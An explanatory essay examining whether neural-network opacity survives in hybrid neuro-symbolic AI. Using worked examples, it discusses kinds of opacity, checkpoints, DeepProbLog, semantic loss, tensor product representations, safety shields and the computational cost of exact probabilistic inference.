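# Does the opacity of neural networks survive in hybrid neural-symbolic AI?

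## What makes a system opaque, and what a hybrid system is

A hybrid, or neuro-symbolic, system is an artificial intelligence system in which a neural part and a symbolic part both contribute to the result. The neural part is a network of simple numerical units, and training on examples sets the strengths of the connections between them. The symbolic part is something a person can write down and read: a list of rules, a program, a search procedure, a solver or a proof checker. Researchers have built hybrid systems since at least the early 1990s. Much of the current interest in them comes from dissatisfaction with neural networks alone, which often give good answers without anyone being able to say how. In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) reviewed 273 studies, published between January 2017 and June 2025, that used symbolic methods to explain or constrain deep networks,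 and classed 123 of them as hybrids.

A system is opaque when its users or makers cannot tell what its parts stand for, or how those parts produce the output. Older symbolic programs were less opaque. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, could list the rules that had led to a diagnosis. But these programs were brittle and worked poorly in complex, noisy environments. Neural networks work much better in such environments, but the mechanism that makes them good at this also makes them hard to interpret.

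### Computing by weak constraints

*The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, gives the plainest account of that mechanism. The three were connectionists, a group of psychologists and computer scientists who modelled thought as the joint activity of many simple units. The paper starts by observing that everyday tasks depend on many pieces of information at once, each of which may be vague and any of which may turn out to be decisive. In one experiment it describes, people listened to a sound halfway between "to" and "the". They heard "the" when the next word was "joke", which people think of first as a noun, and "to" when it was "drive". The later word determined how they heard the earlier one, which is difficult for any program that identifies words strictly from left to right to reproduce.

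In *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues described a network that handles such cases. Each unit stands for a hypothesis, for instance that a certain feature is present. Each connection stands for a constraint between two hypotheses, and its weight is positive if one makes the other more likely and negative if they conflict. A weak constraint is a small numerical influence of this kind. It favours one state over another, but other influences can outweigh it.

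A single number measures how well a whole state of the network agrees with all its constraints:

$$H = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,a_i a_j + \sum_i b_i a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ (0 for off, 1 for on), $w_{ij}$ is the weight between units $i$ and $j$, and $b_i$ is a constant input to unit $i$, called its bias. The sum counts each pair of units once, and a pair adds its weight to the score only if both units are on. Rumelhart and colleagues called this quantity goodness-of-fit. Smolensky called a similar one harmony, and the physicist John Hopfield used the same quantity with its sign reversed and called it energy.

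A simple network for working out what "bat" means in a sentence could have three units: "cave" (the word appears nearby), "animal" (the bat is a flying mammal) and "club" (the bat is for hitting balls). "Cave" supports "animal" with a weight of +2 and opposes "club" with a weight of −1. "Animal" and "club" oppose each other with a weight of −3. "Club" also has a bias of +0.5, as it might for text from a newspaper with a large sports section. The sentence fixes whether "cave" is on. In either case, "animal" and "club" can each be on or off, which gives four possible states.

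| Meanings switched on | H with "cave" on | H with "cave" off |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "animal" only | 2 | 0 |
| "club" only | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| both | −1.5 | −2.5 |

With "cave" on, "animal" alone has the best score. With "cave" off, "club" wins by half a point.

The network updates one unit at a time, without drawing up this table. Each unit adds up its inputs and switches on if the total is above zero or off if it is below. Suppose the network has settled on "club" and then the word "cave" appears. "Animal" receives +2 from "cave" and −3 from "club", so it stays off. "Club" receives its own +0.5 and −1 from "cave", so it switches off. "Animal" then receives only the +2 from "cave" and switches on. The score has climbed from −0.5 through 0 to 2. Hopfield proved in 1982 that when connections have the same weight in both directions and units update one at a time, the score never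 goes down, even though each unit responds only to its own inputs.

The climb can end on a peak that is not the highest. Rumelhart and colleagues built a 16-unit network for the Necker cube, a line drawing that people see as facing first one way, then the other. The network had 65,536 possible on-off states but virtually always reached one of two, which correspond to the two ways of seeing the cube. Under strong input it occasionally got stuck in a third state, an impossible cube with two front faces.

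In the bat network, the rule that caves go with animals belongs to the whole set of weights, not to any single one. With "cave" on, deleting the −1 between "cave" and "club" still leaves "animal" alone with the best score, 2 against 0.5 for "club" alone, although a network that had already settled on "club" would now stay there. Deleting only the −3 between the two meanings also leaves "animal" alone with the best score. But deleting both weights makes the network switch on both meanings at once, with a score of 2.5. So the effect of the −3 in a sentence about caves depends on whether the −1 is there.

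A programmer could write the same choice in one line: if "cave" appears, then "bat" means the animal, otherwise it means the club. That line gives the same answers as the network in both cases, and anyone can read it, dispute it or change it. It handles "The pitcher left his bat in the cave" less well, because the programmer has to notice the problem and write an exception, and later perhaps an exception to the exception. The network only needs a new unit for "pitcher" that supports "club" with +4. "Club" then scores 3.5 against 2 for "animal", and nobody has had to specify how pitchers and caves rank against each other. This helps when there are thousands of such clues. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, takes weak constraints to be the working principle of human intelligence, the only general intelligence known to exist.

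The toy network is easier to understand than real ones because its units have names and a person chose its weights. In a trained network, an automatic procedure sets the weights to reduce errors, and the units generally have no names. As McClelland and colleagues pointed out, a unit may stand for only an aspect of a hypothesis, so that the identity of one word is spread over many units. Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* places the numerical variables of such models below the level of the concepts that people consciously use to describe a task. Most present-day networks pass activations forward through many layers instead of settling as the 1986 models did. But each unit still combines many small influences, any of which the others can outweigh, and the number of weights has grown from a few dozen to billions or more.

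### Three questions inside one word

People who call such a network opaque may be objecting to different things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers routinely called their models interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that it covers several distinct ideas. Hybrid systems raise three questions that need separate answers: what the parts mean, how the output follows from them, and whether a person could survey the whole system.

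Lipton uses "decomposability" for the property that every input, parameter and calculation in a system has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* (Facchini and Termine, 2022) describes the parameters of a deep network as having a merely instrumental meaning, since they are whatever values keep the prediction error small. Even a parameter with a clear label can mislead when read alone. Lipton's example is a simple linear model of flu risk, in which the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity.

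An engineer with access to a network can record every multiplication that leads to its output, but the record alone does not explain how the output follows in terms that mean something to the person asking. In the bat network, "add up the influences and compare" is such an explanation, since the units have labels. Without the labels, the arithmetic would be the same but would no longer explain anything about bats. Facchini and Termine call the lack of such an explanation "inferential opacity". They use "content opacity" for the lack of readable meaning in the stored information, and group the two under "semantic opacity".

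Size can also make a system opaque. Lipton's strictest sense of transparency, simulatability, requires that a person could work through every calculation in reasonable time, given the input and the model. Symbolic systems can fail this test too, and Lipton argues that long rule lists and deep decision trees may be less transparent than a compact network. He also notes that a tree can be far bigger than the path any one decision takes through it. A full binary tree twenty levels deep has more than a million end points, yet each decision passes only twenty tests. A person can follow any single decision in such a tree without knowing what the tree as a whole will do. Stan and colleagues similarly argue that putting rules and programs in symbolic form does not guarantee that people will understand them. Understanding also depends on the length of the clauses, the depth of the tree, and how the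 conditions are named and grouped.

So a system can be opaque in one respect and transparent in another. A rule book of 100,000 lines may have clear terms and valid steps but be too long for anyone to survey. A network of ten unlabelled units is small enough to work through by hand, but doing so teaches the reader nothing about its subject.

Some other distinctions that philosophers have drawn matter less for the choice between neural and hybrid designs. Facchini and Termine's access opacity covers every obstacle to finding out how a system is built and works, including commercial secrecy, the user's lack of training and the system's complexity. A company can keep a set of rules secret as easily as a network, so combining the two does not remove that obstacle. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls opacity from such secrecy "shallow", a matter of power structures. It separates this from "standard"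 opacity, which comes from the method of processing, and "deep" opacity, which concerns the informational content and how it holds up against new methods or additional data. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the best way to make a system transparent varies from case to case. This seems right, because publishing the source code does not make a network transparent if its units have no known meaning.

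Facchini and Termine use "link opacity" for cases in science where a model predicts a phenomenon well but gives too little information about the causes, mechanisms or laws that produce it. The term does not refer to the links between a network's units. A biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a decision tree and a deep network equally opaque, since neither shows the mechanism. Explicit symbols help with this kind of opacity only if they describe causes.

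The same two philosophers object to the common habit of treating networks as inherently opaque and rules as inherently transparent. They note that some researchers in computational neuroscience regard deep networks as the more transparent models of human vision, because a network shows how something built roughly like a brain could see. The objection is fair, and readability therefore depends on who is reading. But opacity is not a matter of taste, because a named condition in a rule is more useful than a column of numbers to someone who has to find out why a car braked, or check that it will brake next time.

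### Checkpoints and faithful explanations

Readable parts are of little use if they don't affect what the system does. An intermediate state is called a checkpoint here if a person can read it and changing it changes what the system does next. For example, a car might have a network that examines the camera image and sets a variable called "red light" to true or false, and a rule that applies the brakes whenever the variable is true. The variable is a checkpoint because an engineer can read it, and if she sets it to false by hand, the car drives on.

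In a different design, a car's network steers and brakes directly from the image, while a separate program prints the caption "red light ahead" on a screen. The caption is just as readable, but it isn't a checkpoint because editing it doesn't affect the driving. The numbers in a middle layer of the network aren't a checkpoint either, because no one can read them, although changing them may well change how the car brakes. A designer can test whether a supposed checkpoint is real by altering it and seeing whether the driving changes.

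A faithful explanation describes the computation that produced the output. This requires more than giving the right answers. The one-line rule about caves agrees with the three-unit network on every input the network can receive, but it is wrong as an explanation of the network. According to the rule, "bat" means the club *because* no cave is mentioned. In the network, the missing cave contributes nothing, and "club" turns on because of its bias. Someone who relied on the rule would also not learn from it that deleting two weights leaves both meanings switched on.

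This matters because many explanations of networks come from outside the computation. Post-hoc interpretability methods draw explanations from a network after training, often, as Lipton notes, without showing precisely how it works. Some extract rules or a decision tree that imitate the network's behaviour. Stan and colleagues say the extracted model should reproduce the original's decisions, since otherwise it may mislead. That is necessary but, as the bat example shows, not sufficient. Lipton adds that the process by which people make a decision may also differ from the process by which they explain it. He still thinks such explanations can be useful, and they can, as long as nobody takes them for a record of how the decision was made.

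Checkpoints help us explain faithfully only what happens after them. Given "red light = true" and the braking rule, an engineer can fully and faithfully explain every step from the variable to the brakes. The checkpoint doesn't help the engineer tell why the network set the variable to true, or whether the network responds to red lights or to something that usually accompanies them.

### Where the network sits

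How much of a hybrid lies on the readable side of its checkpoints depends on what the network does. Researchers disagree about what counts as a hybrid. McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre (1999) distinguish three classes. In modular systems, separate parts exchange results. In unified systems, one network does everything, including the work that rules would normally do. Transformational systems translate between a network and a set of rules. In *Hybridization Beyond Modularity*, Schmid (2026) updates this classification and leaves out modular systems, on the ground that nearly every complex AI system now consists of modules. That is hard to dispute as a remark about engineering, but modular systems are the most interesting class for the question of opacity, because the boundary between two parts is the natural place for a checkpoint. A unified system has no such boundary, so its reader can only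 assume that weights which began as a rule still amount to that rule after training.

In a modular hybrid the network can take four positions.

The network can read the input, as in the car with the braking rule, where it turns an image or a sound into named concepts and explicit rules derive a conclusion from them. It can guide a search. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a tree search explores possible continuations of the game, while networks propose moves and estimate who is winning. It can do the central reasoning and call tools, as when a language model works through a problem in text and uses a calculator for arithmetic or a solver for logic. Or it can write a program that a computer then runs, such as a script that sorts insurance claims, in which case the network need not run when the claims are processed.

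These positions overlap with the best-known classification of neuro-symbolic systems, which the computer scientist Henry Kautz presented in a 2020 lecture and published in 2022. His notation shows which part controls the computation. Square brackets mark a part that the other calls as a subroutine, and a vertical bar marks a handover from one part to the next.

| Kautz's type | How the parts fit together | Position of the network |
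|---|---|---|
| Symbolic Neuro symbolic | Symbols such as words go in and come out; a network does everything between | None of the four, since there is no separate symbolic part |
| Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic problem solver calls a network | Usually guides a search |
| Neuro \| Symbolic | A network turns raw input into symbols, and a reasoner works on them | Reads the input |
| Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro | Rules or solvers supply the training data or labels; the finished system may be a network alone | None of the four, if only the network remains |
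| NeuroSymbolic | The designer compiles rules into the structure of a network | None of the four, since the parts have merged |
| Neuro[Symbolic] | A network calls a symbolic engine when needed | Reasons and calls tools |

The match is loose because Kautz sorted systems by which part has control, while the four positions sort them by what the network is for. A robot whose planner calls a vision network belongs to the same Kautz type as AlphaGo, even though the robot's network reads the input. Program writing has no type of its own. It is closest to Neuro | Symbolic, since the network produces a symbolic object that something else executes, but that object is a procedure rather than a description of the input. According to the University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page, Kautz's recent work is on giving language models formal reasoning tools, which is the arrangement in the last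 row.

The network's position also determines what a person can read. When the network reads the input, the candidate checkpoints are the concepts it fills in, and everything after them is explicit. When it guides a search, the moves and positions are readable, but its preference for one branch over another is given only as a number. When a language model calls tools, a person can read the calls and their results, but the decision to make a call is made inside the network. When a network writes a program, the whole program is readable if it is short enough. Because the network is opaque, it is still unclear why the program takes the form it does, but anyone who can follow the code can work out what it will do with the next claim.

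## Networks that read the input and rules that draw the conclusion

A checkpoint is easiest to find when a network turns raw input into named concepts and the system then applies explicit rules to them. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of this kind that researchers still use as a standard example. It extends ProbLog, a programming language in which facts can have probabilities, by letting a neural network supply some of the probabilities. In the introductory task, the system receives images of two handwritten digits and must add them.

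### Adding two handwritten digits

The programmer writes the rule for addition by hand:

$$\text{addition}(X, Y, Z) \leftarrow \text{digit}(X, A),\; \text{digit}(Y, B),\; Z = A + B$$

The rule means that images X and Y have the sum Z if X shows the digit A, Y shows the digit B, and A plus B is Z. "Digit" is a neural predicate, a condition whose probability comes from a network. For each image, the network produces a probability for each digit from 0 to 9, and these probabilities add up to 1.

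Suppose the network gives the first image a 0.9 probability of being a 3 and 0.1 of being a 2, and the second image a 0.8 probability of being a 2 and 0.2 of being a 3. The two images then have four possible combinations of digits.

| First digit | Second digit | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.02 |

Two of them add up to 5, so

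$$P(\text{sum is } 5) = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

The program calculates this figure in four steps. First, it collects every instance of the rule that is relevant to the question, running the network whenever an instance needs a digit. It combines the instances into one logical formula, here "3 and 2, or 2 and 3". It compiles the formula into a diagram that is quick to evaluate. Finally, it enters the network's probabilities at the bottom of the diagram and works upwards, multiplying at each "and" and adding at each "or".

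A person can follow this calculation. The answer 5 has the highest probability, 0.74, of which 0.72 comes from reading the images as a 3 and a 2, and 0.02 from reading them as a 2 and a 3. The explanation is faithful because it lists the products that the program added up, but it doesn't cover how the network produced its probabilities. The digit network has about 44,000 parameters, and no rule connects the curves in the first image to its 0.9 probability of being a 3. Manhaeve and colleagues write that the logic and the network treat each other "as a black box". This is convenient for the programmer, since the logic needs only the ten probabilities, but it also means that the logic can't explain why the first image counted as a 3.

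The figure 0.74 is also only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. A network can assign a probability of 0.9 to the reading "3" and be wrong far more often than one time in ten. The program multiplies 0.9 by 0.8 because it treats the two readings as independent. If one person wrote both digits, and her 2s tend to look like 3s, the errors will occur together, and the result will be wrong even though the arithmetic is right.

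Suppose someone looks at the second image and sees that it is a 3. She sets the probability of a 3 to 1 and runs the rule again. The program now gives 6 with a probability of 0.9 and 5 with 0.1, so its answer changes from 5 to 6. A person can therefore check the digit and correct the program's answer by changing it. The correction doesn't change the network, though, which will misread the next similar image unless someone also trains it on the correction.

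The rule is as easy to change as the digit. Manhaeve and colleagues trained the system on single digits, then altered the program slightly so that it read lists of digits. The system could then handle three-digit numbers without further training. They also trained an ordinary network to sort pairs of images directly into the 19 possible sums. It learned more slowly, scored lower, and could not handle longer numbers at all. The hybrid lost some accuracy on three-digit numbers because its errors accumulate. A network that reads 98% of digits correctly will get all six digits of such a problem right only about 89% of the time.

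### Where the concepts get their meaning

The training examples gave only the sums, not the individual digits, and the rule converted each sum into a training signal for the network. If the correct sum is 5, raising the probability that the first image is a 3 raises the probability of a correct answer at a rate of 0.8, because the second image is a 2 with a probability of 0.8. Raising the probability that the first image is a 2 does so at a rate of only 0.2. Training therefore pushes the network towards reading the first image as a 3. Learning from sums saves a great deal of labelling, but it allows reasoning shortcuts, in which the network attaches the wrong meanings to the symbols and the final answers are still correct.

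Concept bottleneck models deal with this by labelling the concepts too. A network first predicts a set of concepts that people have defined, and a second stage works out the answer from them. A bottleneck model for X-rays might predict "bone spur" and "narrow joint space" and derive a diagnosis from them. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) compares the neural predicates of DeepProbLog to such a bottleneck, since in both designs a person can trace a prediction back to named symbols and correct them. However, someone has to choose a suitable vocabulary and, usually, label examples of every concept. Newer "label-free" versions use pretrained language and vision models to attach the names, which saves labour but can carry over those models' mistakes about what the names mean. Even with labels, the numerical value of a concept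 can carry information beyond the concept itself, which is called concept leakage.

Intermediate arrangements are also possible. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2026) describes DomiKnowS, a Python framework that allows a separate training signal for every concept. If a programmer has labels for some digits as well as for the sums, the network can learn from both.

How much a person learns from the concepts also depends on how much of the work the rules do. In another of Manhaeve and colleagues' tasks, the input is a short arithmetic problem in words that contains three numbers. Networks choose the order of the numbers, the first operation, whether to swap the intermediate result with the remaining number, and the second operation. The program then does the arithmetic. For "Ann has 3 boxes of 4 apples and eats 2", a correct trace would be 3 × 4 = 12, then 12 − 2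 = 10. Anyone can check these steps, and the system answered 96 to 97 per cent of problems correctly. But the hard part of a word problem is deciding to multiply, and that decision happens inside a network.

Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, describe a fake-news detector with an even shorter chain of reasoning. It estimates three probabilities for a post with a picture: that someone manipulated the image, that the image and the text disagree, and that the image comes from a different context. Its single rule classifies the post as fake if any of the three is true. A moderator learns which suspicion led to the verdict, which is useful, but not what in the image raised it, and that is most of what she would want to know before taking the post down.

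### The same rule as a penalty during training

A designer can also use the rule of addition while the network learns and then throw it away. Suppose a network reads both images and has three outputs: the first digit, the second digit and the sum. Nothing in its structure makes the sum match the digits. During training, the designer adds a penalty for outputs that break the rule. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, proposed such a penalty, which they called semantic loss. It is proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability that outputs drawn at random from the network's predictions would satisfy the rule:

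$$L = -\ln P(\text{the outputs satisfy the rule})$$

If the network gives the digits the same probabilities as before and gives the sum 5 a probability of 1, its outputs satisfy the rule with a probability of 0.74. The penalty is −ln 0.74, or about 0.30. It would be 0 if the outputs were certain to agree, and it grows without limit as agreement becomes less likely. Xu and colleagues define the penalty for separate yes-or-no variables, while this example applies the same idea to digits, each of which takes exactly one of ten values. Training adjusts the weights to lower this penalty together with the ordinary one for wrong answers.

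Belle and Marcus (2026) remark in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that training with a penalty and DeepProbLog do essentially the same job when they compute the adjustments to the network. After training, DeepProbLog still has its rule and applies it to every new pair of images. The network trained with the penalty has only its weights, so it may print 3 and 2 as the digits and 6 as the sum. A person can read the printed digits, like the caption in the car that steers directly from the camera image, but changing the 2 to a 3 does not change the sum.

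Two experiments by Xu and colleagues give an idea of how often a network breaks a rule it was trained to follow. In one, a network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a small grid with some edges missing. The rule required the marked edges to form a valid path between the points. In the other, a network had to predict how people would rank four kinds of sushi from how they ranked six others, and the rule required exactly one kind in each place.

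| | Paths that obeyed the rule | Paths entirely correct | Rankings that obeyed the rule | Rankings entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without semantic loss | 6.99% | 5.62% | 2.72% | 1.01% |
| With semantic loss | 69.89% | 28.51% | 55.28% | 13.59% |

The penalty helped enormously, but about three in ten paths and more than four in ten rankings still broke the rule. Xu and colleagues deliberately chose hard rules and simple networks, so a good modern system would presumably break the rules less often. Still, a penalty can only make violations rarer. Marra and colleagues distinguish between encouraging a system to comply and making it comply, and they class penalties as encouragement because training can trade them off against other goals. Belle and Marcus, who strongly advocate hybrid systems, also concede that a network may not obey such rules after training.

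Turning a rule into a penalty also makes the rule harder for a person to read or change. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) states that semantic loss works only with propositional logic, whereas DeepProbLog uses first-order logic. Propositional logic has no variables that range over objects, so a rule must spell out each case. The one-line rule of addition becomes an equivalent list of a hundred cases, from "0 and 0 make 0" to "9 and 9 make 18".

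Logic Tensor Networks keep the first-order formulas but replace the probabilities with fuzzy truth values. In this family of systems, as Belle and Marcus explain, the outputs of networks appear in logical formulas as degrees of truth between 0 and 1. With one common set of fuzzy operations, "and" multiplies two degrees of truth, while "or" adds them and subtracts their product. The claim that the sum is 5 then has a truth value of 0.72 + 0.02 − 0.72 × 0.02, or about 0.73. That is close to the probability of 0.74, but it is a degree of truth, not a probability, and it can depend on how someone writes the formula. For example, a statement with a truth value of 0.9 drops to 0.81 if a programmer joins it to itself with "and", even though the repetition doesn't change its meaning. Xu and colleagues criticise fuzzy penalties for this dependence on wording. Semantic loss always gives logically equivalent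 formulas the same penalty.

Manhaeve and colleagues describe a 2017 application of Logic Tensor Networks that used the formulas as an extra penalty during training. Used this way, the formulas leave the reader in the same position as semantic loss does. An engineer who keeps the formulas can still evaluate them on new outputs and treat a low truth value as a warning, but the network's answer will stand unless someone adds a mechanism to overrule it.

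One such mechanism is in DomiKnowS, which can pass the network's predictions to an optimisation program at run time. The program changes them where necessary to satisfy the constraints. CCN+, another framework that Sinha and colleagues describe, modifies the network's output layer so that the results comply with the requirements. Both put rules back into the running system, where a person can inspect them.

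### Symbols stored inside the network

Some researchers think it is a mistake to separate the network from the rules. Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022) argue in *Neurocompositional computing* that separate neural and symbolic machines are not enough, because thought does not divide cleanly into parts that need discrete structure and parts that need continuous quantities. In an example from speech, they place the *t* in the French phrase *petit ami* partly at the end of the first word and partly at the beginning of the second.

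Their alternative stores a whole symbol structure in a network's activations. It separates the symbols, or fillers, from the positions they occupy, or roles. In "lockable", the filler "lock" has the left role and the filler "able" the right one. Each filler and each role is a vector, which is a list of numbers. To bind a filler to its role, the network forms their tensor product by multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. The structure is the sum of these products. With "lock" as (2, 1), "able" as (1, 3), the left role as (0.6, 0.8) and the right role as (0.8, −0.6), it looks like this:

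$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\otimes(0.6,\ 0.8)\;+\;\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\otimes(0.8,\ {-0.6})\;=\;\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Nobody could tell from the four numbers on the right alone that they stand for "lockable", but someone who knows the role vectors can recover the parts exactly. To find the left part, she multiplies the first number in each row by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, then adds the two products. The first row gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 and the second gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, so the left part is (2, 1), the vector for "lock".

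So a tensor product is readable to anyone who has the key. The key is known if a designer chose the vectors, but if a network learned them, researchers have to work it out, and so far they have managed this only in part. Smolensky and colleagues describe a model that learned its own roles while being trained to answer questions about Wikipedia articles. Some of these roles matched familiar features of grammar, such as the plural, while others matched no standard category. The part that researchers could read was still useful for diagnosing errors. The model sometimes assigned the "Who" in "Dr. Who" the filler appropriate to a question word, and when it did, it was five times as likely to give a wrong answer.

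A more striking result comes from a network that converted simple English instructions into commands for an imaginary robot. After training, the researchers found that tensor products described its internal vectors very closely. When they subtracted the part for "twice" from the vector for "jump twice" and added the part for "thrice", the output changed from two jumps to three. They replaced five of the eight words in a longer instruction this way, and the network produced the 30 correct commands for the new instruction instead of the original 13. These vectors are checkpoints by the test of altering a state and watching what happens. However, the network was an ordinary one, and the researchers had not built this structure into it. The artificial language was also tiny and very regular, and training had covered it thoroughly. A network trained on the whole of English might not store its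 sentences so neatly.

IBM makes a bolder claim for its logical neural networks. In Communications of the ACM's *Neurosymbolic AI*, Asim Munawar, a programme director at the company, says their neural and symbolic sides are aspects of the same thing, like the wave and particle aspects of light. He rejects systems in which separate neural and symbolic parts exchange messages. He adds that IBM's network can learn new rules.

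This describes how the system is built but does not settle whether anyone can read it. If every unit stands for one element of a formula, such as an "and" or an "or", and still does so after training, then a person can read the whole network as a set of rules, which would be better than a single checkpoint between two parts. But training changes the weights, which can make a label inaccurate. For example, a unit might be labelled "the light is red and the car is moving". If training gives the first condition nearly all the weight and the second almost none, the unit responds to red lights whether or not the car is moving, and the "and" in its label is wrong. A reader would have to check every unit for this problem. In DeepProbLog, the explicit rule stays exactly as the programmer wrote it, so the reader has to worry only about the meaning of "digit". The magazine article reports Munawar's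 claim without any evidence that the labels remain accurate through training. Until someone shows that they do, the absence of a boundary counts against the design, because there is no agreed place to look for errors.

### Rules that block actions

Engineers sometimes add rules to a system only to stop it from doing certain things, which is usually called shielding. The network outputs an action, and a rule layer, the shield, checks it against a list of prohibitions before the system carries it out. If the action is forbidden, the shield rejects it or substitutes a permitted one. In a self-driving car, a shield might contain the rule "if the light is red, do not enter the junction" and apply the brakes whenever the network's output would break that rule.

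The shield can also operate while the network is still learning by trial and error, so the network does not have to learn from crashes. Delvecchio and colleagues cite experiments with simulated agents that compared shielding with giving the agent extra reward for following the rules. Shielding did better when the rules exactly matched the requirements of the task, but the extra reward did better in tasks that demanded a lot of exploration.

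A shield's rules are easy to read, however opaque the network behind it is. That makes shielding attractive for safety, but Marra and colleagues point out that its guarantees rest on assumptions about perception and the environment. The rule in the car applies to a variable called "red light", which a network sets. The shield can guarantee that the car never enters a junction while "red light" is true. If the network misses one red light in a hundred, the shield will do nothing at that light. The car may still stop if the driving network detects the light in some other way, but if both networks rely on the same camera image, they will probably both miss it.

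One response is to give the shield the probability of a red light instead of a simple true or false. Delvecchio and colleagues describe a system from 2023 that combines the probabilities of actions, the probabilities of conditions in the environment and explicit safety rules in a single logical program. Suppose the driving network would enter the junction with a probability of 0.9 and stop with a probability of 0.1, and the light is red with a probability of 0.3. Entering is then safe with a probability of 0.7, and stopping is always safe. If the shield weights each action by the network's probability of choosing it times the probability that it is safe, entering has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and stopping has a weight of 0.1. The car then enters with a probability of 0.63 / 0.73, or about 0.86. The calculation is transparent, and it hardly slows the car down. A designer could instead forbid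 entry whenever the probability of a red light is above 0.05, but then the car would stop at many green lights. An engineer can tell which of these policies the car follows by reading the rules, but she has to test the network to find out how many red lights the car will run.

The shield needs only the present state to apply a rule about the next action, but a rule such as "never get into a position from which you can't brake in time" requires it to consider what might happen over many steps. Marra and colleagues note that this can greatly increase computation.

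### What happens when the rules multiply

According to Marra and colleagues, a hybrid system can typically count as "interpretable by design" if the complexity of its symbolic reasoning is bounded and its network and rules use the symbols with the same meaning. Their paper came out of discussions at an October 2026 workshop of the CNRS, the French national research organisation.

These conditions are sensible, and stricter than what is usually claimed for hybrid systems. But a bound on complexity can be set by what a machine can compute or by what a person can read, and the first can be far higher. For example, a system might read two handwritten three-digit numbers and compute the probability that they add up to 999. There are 1,000 pairs with that sum, from 000 + 999 to 999 + 000, and a complete explanation of the probability has a term for each. Nobody will read all 1,000 terms, even though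 each is as clear as "3 and 2 make 5".

Exact answers are hard for machines to compute because they require adding up every case in which the rules hold. Computer scientists call this weighted model counting, and it is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P hard"). A #P problem requires counting all the solutions to a puzzle, such as a timetable, instead of finding just one, and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every #P problem. Nobody knows a method that solves all #P-hard problems in a reasonable time. Two images of single digits have 100 possible readings, six have a million, and twenty have 10²⁰.

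Often the rules have a structure that makes the sum much shorter. To find the probability that two three-digit numbers add up to 999, a program can work through the columns from right to left, remembering only whether there is a 1 to carry. It then has to consider 100 pairs of digits in the first column and 200 cases in each of the other two, 500 in all instead of a million. Compilers for probabilistic logic use this kind of structure where they can, turning the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Evaluating the circuit takes time proportional to its size, but in the worst case its size grows exponentially with the formula.

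Another approach is to stop the search for solutions early. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) discusses how DeepProbLog programs could use a logic oracle, a procedure that answers logical questions during the search. In related work that Marra and colleagues describe, such a search explores cases one at a time without writing out the whole formula first, and keeps an upper and a lower bound on the answer. In the two-digit example, suppose the search has examined "3 and 2", which gives the right sum and has a probability of 0.72, and "3 and 3", which gives the wrong sum and has a probability of 0.18. The remaining cases have a total probability of 0.10, so the probability that the sum is 5 lies between 0.72 and 0.82. If that is precise enough, the search can end.

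Scallop, a framework similar to DeepProbLog, can keep only the few most probable ways of reaching an answer. If it kept just one, it would put the probability of a 5 at 0.72 instead of 0.74. The probability would be slightly wrong, but the explanation would be better, because the largest term would then be a complete account of the calculation instead of a partial one.

Sinha and colleagues measured how these choices affect speed by running DeepProbLog, Scallop and DomiKnowS on four small tasks. One task was to add two digits, and another was to decide whether a simple picture contained a red shape above a blue circle. The table gives the time in milliseconds per example, averaged over five runs.

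| Framework | Digit sum, testing | Shapes, training | Shapes, testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 3.24 | 755.13 | 363.81 |
| Scallop | 2.35 | 13.17 | 22.66 |
| DomiKnowS | 2.34 | 81.02 | 60.52 |

On the digits, their speeds are similar. On the shapes, DeepProbLog, which computed exact answers, took about 16 times as long as Scallop in testing and 57 times as long in training. Although the pictures contain at most about five objects, several pairs of objects may fit the description, and the same circle may belong to more than one pair, so the program can't just add up the probabilities as it does for the digits. Systems can also be slow for reasons other than exactness. On a task with arithmetic problems, DomiKnowS took about 70 milliseconds per example in testing, while DeepProbLog took 5. These measurements of speed don't show which system's reasoning a person would find easiest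 to follow.

Marra and colleagues warn against concluding that hybrid systems cannot grow. They cite work on protein design that replaced the exact calculation with local approximations and so could train on samples with several thousand interacting amino acids. The approximations make the computation manageable, but they do less to help a reader, who can inspect any one of the constraints on such a protein but cannot follow how thousands of them together led to the design.

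Rules can also reduce accuracy. Delvecchio and colleagues compared seven hybrid systems with purely neural competitors. Five of the hybrids did worse, by between 3.7 and 20 points on the scales of their respective tests. Two did better, although one of these was scored as correct if either of its two best answers was right. The competitors date from 2020 to 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's strongest networks. Factors other than readable rules also contribute to the gap. The system that trailed by 20 points checks factual claims by building an explicit proof, and Delvecchio and colleagues attribute its deficit to a small training set, whereas its rival could learn from large amounts of unlabelled text.

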